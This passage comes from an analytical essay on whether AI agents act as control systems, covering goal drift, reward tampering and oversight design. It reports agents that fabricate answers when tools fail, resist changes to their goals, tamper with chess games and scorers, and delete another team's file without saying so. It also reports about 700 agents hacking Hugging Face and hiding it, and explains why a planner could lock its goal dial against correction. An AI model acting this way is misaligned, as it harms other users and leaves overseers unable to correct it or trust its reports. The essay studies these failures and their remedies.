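In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident answer that the agent had never obtained. After giving such an answer, an agent that controlled only whether it had answered would have no error left to correct, while one that controlled the answer's accuracy still would. But the agent may not have been controlling anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that we should expect false statements from a system trained to predict text with little context. Fabrication fell when a second model supplied an error signal that had been missing, by checking the agent's work against the tools' actual outputs and identifying what the agent should correct.

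### When the goal changes

An agent managing a fund might be told to stop maximising profit and start minimising carbon emissions. If it worked as a controller, it would buy cleaner shares and sell the high-emission ones it already held, because those would now count as error. An active inference agent would do the same if the instruction replaced its preferences. But if it had to infer its goal from everything it had read, including the record of its own past actions, those actions would count as evidence for the old goal.

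Suppose the instruction favours the new goal by 1,000 to 1 and each past action favours the old goal by 2 to 1. After eight past actions, the odds still favour the new goal by about 4 to 1, but after fifteen they favour the old goal by about 33 to 1.

A reward-maximiser with a trained policy would switch to the new goal if its training had included such changes, and might otherwise keep pursuing the old one out of habit. A planner that still expected to be rewarded for the old goal would have a reason to resist the change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) note in *Technical Report* that language models have sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

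Arike and colleagues put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either profit or low emissions. Each agent then received news stories and emails that favored the other goal but contained no order to change. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without this pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal greatly reduced the drift.

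In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to its main goal of low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, after up to 64 quarters. The agents tended to do worse at selling shares they already held, although their instructions required it.

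To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Such copying would fit either a habit or an agent that infers its goal from its past.

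In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which resisted 30 quarters of pressure almost perfectly. But when the newer models took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

The reversal test came closest to turning a thermostat's dial. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the original instructions to demand low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned at length before acting usually switched.

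In another test, most models recognised that the goal had changed and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they already had. The instructions said that the whole budget had to serve the goal, so unclear wording probably doesn't explain this. A system that controlled the make-up of the fund would have sold those shares. The new goal seems to have changed what these models did each quarter more than the result they were trying to maintain.

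Models also differ in whose instructions they follow. When the fund's standing instructions required profit and a user demanded low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the standing instructions in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that drift appears to depend on how well an instruction fits the model's own values, on pressure, and on accumulated context. Instructions may therefore compete with goals from training, as two control systems do when they have different reference values for the same variable.

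### When the detour is a cheat

Some of the new means agents find are unwelcome. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. The earlier o1-preview attempted this in 36%. The models changed their means but kept the goal of a recorded win, which isn't the same as winning at chess.

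The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

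| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences mean little. But the rates vary enormously overall, so cheating can't be an unavoidable result of building an agent from a language model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. CyberScoop reports that more capable models in the study weren't more likely to cheat, and that the researchers blame training methods. Rates may also change quickly. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public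 model it had tested with the same set-up. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, has one of the lowest rates in the table, though the two organisations used different tasks.

These rates don't show whether an agent cheats to get its work accepted or out of habit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer, with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Nearly all agents copied a teammate's cheat if it was labeled "accepted", but most also copied it if it was labeled "rejected", even though an agent that wanted only acceptance should have avoided a cheat that had just failed.

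The effect also carried over to new tasks. On a problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Acceptance clearly influences these agents, but so does seeing others cheat, much as it did in the investment fund.

### A test for an AI agent's controlled variable

An experimenter could adapt the test for the controlled variable to an agent that keeps a shop's online prices matched to a supplier's file. A program checks most of the prices and displays "no errors" when they match. A manager also sends comments. The experimenter disturbs one thing at a time, in many separate runs.

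| If the agent holds fixed | A wrong price that the checker misses | A complaint about a correct list | The usual update command stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accuracy of the list | Corrects it | Leaves the list alone | Finds another way |
| The "no errors" message | Leaves it | Leaves the list alone | Finds another way |
| The manager's approval | Leaves it unless the manager might notice | Changes the list | Finds another way |
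| Its usual routine | Leaves it | Leaves the list alone | Repeats the command |

Each row has a different pattern, so three disturbances are enough to distinguish the four candidates. If the experimenter plants 100 wrong prices and only five remain, something has cancelled 95% of the disturbance. The experimenter should then block the agent from reading the price list while still letting it change prices. If the agent was controlling the list's accuracy, the corrections should stop.

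If the agent does control accuracy, further tests could separate the accounts. The experimenter could let it see that its score is final, leave it running and then alter a price. A controller would correct the price, but a maximiser rewarded only once would not. If each correction used up part of a limited budget, a maximiser should start to ignore small errors, while a loop with a fixed gain should not. The experimenter could also offer a log showing who had altered a price that could no longer be changed. Only an active inference agent would have a reason to spend resources to read it.

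However, language models learn from text about people, and a conscientious employee would correct the price and ask who had changed it. A model could imitate both responses without working as any of the theories describes. Testing it in unfamiliar settings and examining its internal activity would help tell the difference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines these approaches by changing an agent's environment in controlled ways and checking whether its internal activity contains information about the goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant things that looked like goals could distract it. In the shop, the experimenter could search for an internal signal that tracks the mismatch between the list and the file, then alter that signal directly. If the agent began to "correct"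 prices that were already right, that would be strong evidence that the signal was the error in a control loop.

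## Whether a target value limits what an AI agent will do

An agent that keeps a shop's price list accurate has nothing to correct once every price is right, whereas one that maximises the shop's profit is never finished, because the profit could always be higher. Some AI safety researchers therefore hope that an agent with a target to hold will be safer than one with a quantity to maximise.

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues for giving AI agents target values by comparing the agents to living things, which need enough food and warmth but suffer from too much of either. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop. A surplus would count as an error, so the agent would have a reason to avoid making 1,000.

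Pihlakas also wants agents to have several targets at once, and suggests penalising them for the sum of the squared errors. Suppose an agent is 10 units short of food and 10 short of water, and can collect only 10 units in total. If it collects only food, its penalty is 0 + 100 = 100. If it collects 5 of each, the penalty is 25 + 25 = 50, so it divides its effort. An agent that maximised the total number of units would have no reason to prefer the even split. The sum of squares works much like the drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning.

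The design has weaknesses, several of which Pihlakas points out. A target that the agent can't reach may take up all its effort, because it always has the largest error. Squaring can also understate harm spread across many people. Ten units of harm to one person add 100 to the penalty, but one unit to each of ten people adds only 10. And a target that limits an agent at each moment may not limit it over time. For example, a thermostat can keep a furnace burning gas all winter.

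How much power an agent needs also depends on the scale of its goal. Holding the Earth's average temperature at a chosen value would take far more power than maximising the sales of one shop.

### Whether language models keep a balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold such targets over long runs. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each task. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one bodily quantity near a target by choosing how much to eat at each step. Random changes pushed the quantity up or down. If it rose too high, the model could only eat nothing and wait. After every step, the model saw the new level and a reward that fell if the level was too far from the target in either direction.

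Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often controlled both well at first, then let one quantity move further and further from its target. The table shows part of GPT-4o mini's worst run.

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
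| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 45 | 0 | 80 | −2 | 955 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |

From step 31, each amount the model added to B was usually 5 units larger than the last. But it was still controlling A. At step 100, when A was 6 below its target, the model added 6 to A and nothing to B.

In another task, the models could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two goals. Each goal had diminishing returns, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested only for the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units for one goal and 154 for the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 units for one goal and 1,105 for the other.

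The models also had to harvest potatoes that grew back faster when more remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20, then took 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in a repeating cycle, although it could have taken a steady amount.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that once a model starts to fail, it usually doesn't recover. They prefer to study individual runs because averages hide the pattern. Failures start at different steps, and if one run has too much of A and another too much of B, the average can look balanced. This is a good reason to look at single runs, but without an overall failure rate, readers can't tell how common the worst runs are.

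The researchers compare these models to runaway optimisers. The comparison describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain it. The reward fell as the surplus grew, so an agent maximising it would have stopped eating. A later abstract of *BioBlue* suggests the models were copying patterns in their own recent actions, as the agents running the investment fund seemed to do. Copying could explain the steady increases of 5, but the researchers don't know why it happens only when there are two goals.

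Writing a target into a language model's instructions does not give it a feedback loop that reliably holds that target. Two ordinary thermostats could have held A and B near their targets indefinitely. Both models are old, however, and newer ones drifted much less in the investment fund.

### Ten paperclips and endless checking

Even an agent that reliably pursues a finite target may not stop after reaching it. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made ten, it can still recheck them to become more certain of the count. Since it values nothing else, checking is always better than stopping, and it could turn ever more of the world's resources into equipment for checking.

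Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if there are exactly ten paperclips, and is 99% sure that there are. If each recount cuts the chance of an uncorrected mistake by 90%, the first raises the expected reward by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. The gain never reaches zero, so the agent will keep recounting forever if recounting doesn't reduce its reward. If each recount reduces the reward by 0.001, the agent recounts once and stops.

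A penalty on effort therefore solves the problem in this example if it covers everything the agent might use. A deadline can also help. If the agent must have ten paperclips by noon, nothing it does in the afternoon can improve the result.

A basic control loop with a target of ten paperclips would stop acting once it perceived ten, because its error would be zero and it doesn't measure how uncertain its perception is. It would also stop at nine if its camera had counted one paperclip twice. A designer might add a higher loop that controls the agent's confidence that there are ten. If the reference value for confidence were 99%, the agent could stop, but if it were 100%, some error would always remain.

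An active inference agent has a reason to check even if it doesn't care about being right, because checking provides information. At 99% confidence, a perfect recount has an expected information gain of 0.056. If recounting and resting are otherwise equal, the agent is only about 6% more likely to recount than to rest when the precision of its choices is 1, but about 270 times more likely when the precision is 100.

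Pihlakas recognises that safety goals can cause the same problem. An agent that had to be certain it had never harmed anyone might use all its resources on checking. The proposed solution is to make each further check worth less, until other goals matter more. This works only if the agent has other goals and the value of each further check falls faster than the effort it takes.

### When a person wants a different value

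A control loop opposes anything that moves its variable, and the cause may be a person who disagrees with the target. Suppose an agent heats a storeroom to hold it at 20°C when it is 0°C outside. Someone who wants the room at 10°C brings in a second unit, which can heat or cool. Both loops have a gain of 30. The room's temperature, *p*, is the sum of their outputs:

p = 30(20 − p) + 30(10 − p) = 900 − 60p

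This gives p = 900/61, or about 14.8. The agent's output is 30 × (20 − 14.75), or about +157 degrees of warming, and the other unit's is about −143. Without the second unit, the agent would need only 19 degrees of warming to keep the room close to its target. With it, the two units together do more than fifteen times as much work, and the room settles at neither the agent's target nor the temperature the person wants.

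Better controllers make the conflict worse. If both gains rise to 300, the room stays near 15°C but the outputs reach about 1,500 in each direction. With integrators, the outputs would keep growing until one unit reached its limit, and the stronger unit would then control the temperature. For example, if the person's unit could remove no more than 50 degrees and the agent still had a gain of 30, the room would settle at 17.7°C.

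The person would do better to turn the agent's dial to 10°C. Powers noted that an experimenter who disagrees with a volunteer's reference value can only stop the experiment and persuade the volunteer to change that value. The designer of a machine can make its reference value easy to change.

Pihlakas argues that agents with targets should accept changes to those targets, because they expect the changes and have little to gain from preventing them once they are at rest. This is true of a thermostat, which doesn't perceive its dial, but less clearly true of an agent that plans ahead. If the agent judges the future by its present target of 20°C, turning the dial to 10°C would cause years of error, so the agent has a reason to lock the dial. If it judges the future by whatever the dial will show, it has a reason to turn the dial to 0°C and switch off the heater. Pihlakas wants agents neither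 to resist changes to their targets nor to cause them, but acknowledges that the details still need work.

### Satisfying the signal

The agent can also remove its error by warming the thermometer instead of the room. All three kinds of agent can fail like this, though in different ways.

A simple controller can only adjust the heater, so it won't search for other ways to warm its thermometer. But, as with the candle near the thermostat, anything else that warms the thermometer can leave the room cold. A controller that learns by reorganisation could do more harm, because if a random change in its behaviour warmed only the thermometer, the error would vanish and the new behaviour would stay. Powers's remedy was to protect the input, so that it depends only on the condition the user cares about. A designer could also put a second thermometer across the room and add a loop that responds when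 the two disagree.

An active inference agent can simply come to believe that the room is warm. If it expects 20°C with nine times the precision of a thermometer that reads 15°C, it will believe the temperature is 19.5°C. While its heater works, this mistaken belief helps raise the reading. If the heater breaks, the agent may tell its owner that the room is nearly warm enough.

An active inference agent can also choose evidence that suits its preferences. Suppose it believes a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and it can look at either an accurate gauge or a stuck one that always reads "warm". If its preferred probability of reading "warm" is 0.8, both gauges have an expected free energy of 0.22, because the value of the accurate gauge's information exactly offsets the risk of a "cold" reading. If the preferred probability is 0.99, the expected free energy is 0.01 for the stuck gauge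 and 1.61 for the accurate one, so the agent looks at the stuck one. It favors the accurate gauge only when the preferred probability is below 0.8, because the value of the information then outweighs the risk.

One remedy is to give the agent preferences about the room's actual temperature instead of the gauge's reading. Choosing the false gauge doesn't make the room any warmer, so it no longer improves the score. But the agent will still be misled if its model treats the false gauge as accurate.

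A reward-maximiser can fail in an equivalent way through reward tampering, which means changing the process that calculates its reward. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes Anthropic research in which models that had learned to flatter users later altered evaluation checklists and tried to tamper with their own reward functions. Designers can keep the reward calculation where the agent can't reach it. They can also have the agent judge every plan by its present reward function, so that a plan to rewrite the function looks worthless. But such an agent may also see a person's correction to the function as harmful, just as the heating agent had a reason to lock its dial.

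A signal can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes language models that, when trained on reward, learn to produce a narrow range of answers. Each answer scores well, so the reward improves, but the model copes less well with reworded questions. A measure that scores one answer at a time can't detect the narrowing. The paper's remedy is to measure the variety of the answers as well, which works for this failure but requires someone to anticipate the failure first.

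### Making strong action expensive

An agent may use extreme means to reach a modest goal, so some designs limit the means directly. The simplest design penalizes effort, which lowers the optimal gain. The next table shows what happens in the storeroom when the agent's gain changes and the person's unit keeps its gain of 30.

| Agent's gain | Temperature with the agent alone | Temperature with both units | Agent's warming in the conflict |
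|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.4°C | 14.8°C | 157 |
| 10 | 18.2°C | 12.2°C | 78 |
| 1 | 10°C | 10°C | 10 |

The agent with a gain of 1 gives way completely, but it also can't keep the room at 20°C when nobody objects. A penalty on effort can't solve this, because it weakens the agent's resistance to cold weather and people alike. To resist the weather but yield to its owner, the agent has to perceive which of them is changing the temperature.

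A penalty on effort also doesn't discourage harmful actions that are easy. If an agent needs storage space, deleting another team's file may take less effort than finding space legitimately.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how unusual an agent's plans can be. The designer supplies a source of ordinary plans, such as those people would make. The agent ranks these plans by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction, weighted by how common each plan is.

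Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 involves tampering with the score. A maximiser would certainly choose such a plan if it had the highest expected reward. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of plans would choose one at most 1% of the time, because limiting the choice to a hundredth of the plans makes each plan at most a hundred times as likely.

This guarantee weakens with repetition. An agent with a 1% chance of tampering on each task has a 63% chance of tampering at least once over 100 independent tasks. The guarantee also depends on the ordinary plans being safe, and the agent can't choose a brilliant plan that isn't among them.

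Developers use a related idea when they train language models on human feedback. They penalise the model for moving too far from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of itself. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared this penalty with a bonus for varied output in models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. The bonus didn't prevent the models from over-optimising the reward, which means raising it at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. At the higher learning rate, all of them did so quickly, whatever the size of the bonus. The penalty kept each change to the policy small, though models still over-optimised when the researchers relaxed it. Variety alone is therefore a poor safeguard, at least in models of this size, because an agent can act unpredictably while moving steadily away from acceptable behaviour.

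### Permission as something to control

Another approach is to make permission a controlled variable, so that acting without it creates an error. Pihlakas similarly suggests including "be agreeable" and low impact among an agent's targets. The agent that uploads a file without the required scan would then still have an error to correct after the file arrived.

Adding a penalty for acting without permission to a sum of squared errors doesn't ensure that an agent will wait for permission. Suppose that penalty is 1,000. An agent whose task error is 10 would face a penalty of 100 for waiting, so it would wait. But if the task error grew to 40, the penalty for waiting would be 1,600 and the agent would go ahead. Squaring gives the most weight to the largest error, so the agent would ignore its owner when the task is going badly.

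Pihlakas discusses giving some constraints absolute priority, but warns that the agent might then accept enormous losses elsewhere to avoid a trivial violation. In Powers's hierarchy, a higher system could instead control permission by setting the task's reference value. If permission was missing, it could withdraw the task, which would leave no task error to outweigh permission.

However, permission is still a perception, so an agent could obtain it by leaving out an important fact, asking whoever was most likely to agree, or forging a message. The designer would have to protect this signal as carefully as the thermometer. An agent that needed permission for every small step would also be of little use, and one that decided when to ask could misjudge which steps mattered.

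### Preferring to fail

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) requires a model that can't finish a task by permitted means to fail the task rather than work around the rules. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code also forbids models from ever resisting correction or shutdown, and counts any violation as a failure. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cited an incident in July in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done.

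A basic control loop keeps acting for as long as its task is unfinished. Pihlakas and colleagues quote an Anthropic study which found that internal activity representing desperation helped cause a model to cheat after it had repeatedly failed software tests. A rule that accepts honest failure as a result changes what the agent has to hold fixed, so the agent can stop without succeeding.

Training has to make honest failure better than cheating, and scoring violations as failures may not be enough. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure 0, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and the grader catches cheating 60% of the time and otherwise counts it as a success. Cheating then scores 0.4 on average, while an honest attempt scores 0.3.

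| What the model does | Average reward if a caught violation scores 0 | Average reward if a caught violation scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Reports that it can't do the task | 0 | 0 |

If a caught violation counts only as a failure, cheating scores highest. With the extra penalty, an honest attempt scores higher than cheating, and so does admitting failure when the task is impossible. But if the grader caught only 40% of violations, cheating would still score 0.2 on average, so a model with an impossible task would have a reason to cheat. Penalizing only the violations the grader catches could also teach the model to hide them.

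Microsoft's draft code of conduct is 37 pages long and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft planned to collect public comments for six weeks before using the draft in training, so it came with no evidence of how well it works.

To test whether a model has learned to report failure rather than break a rule, researchers could mix tasks that it can complete only by breaking a rule with tasks that look equally hopeless but have an honest solution. A model that had learned this well would report failure on the first kind and keep looking for a solution on the second. One that had only learned to give up would report failure on both.
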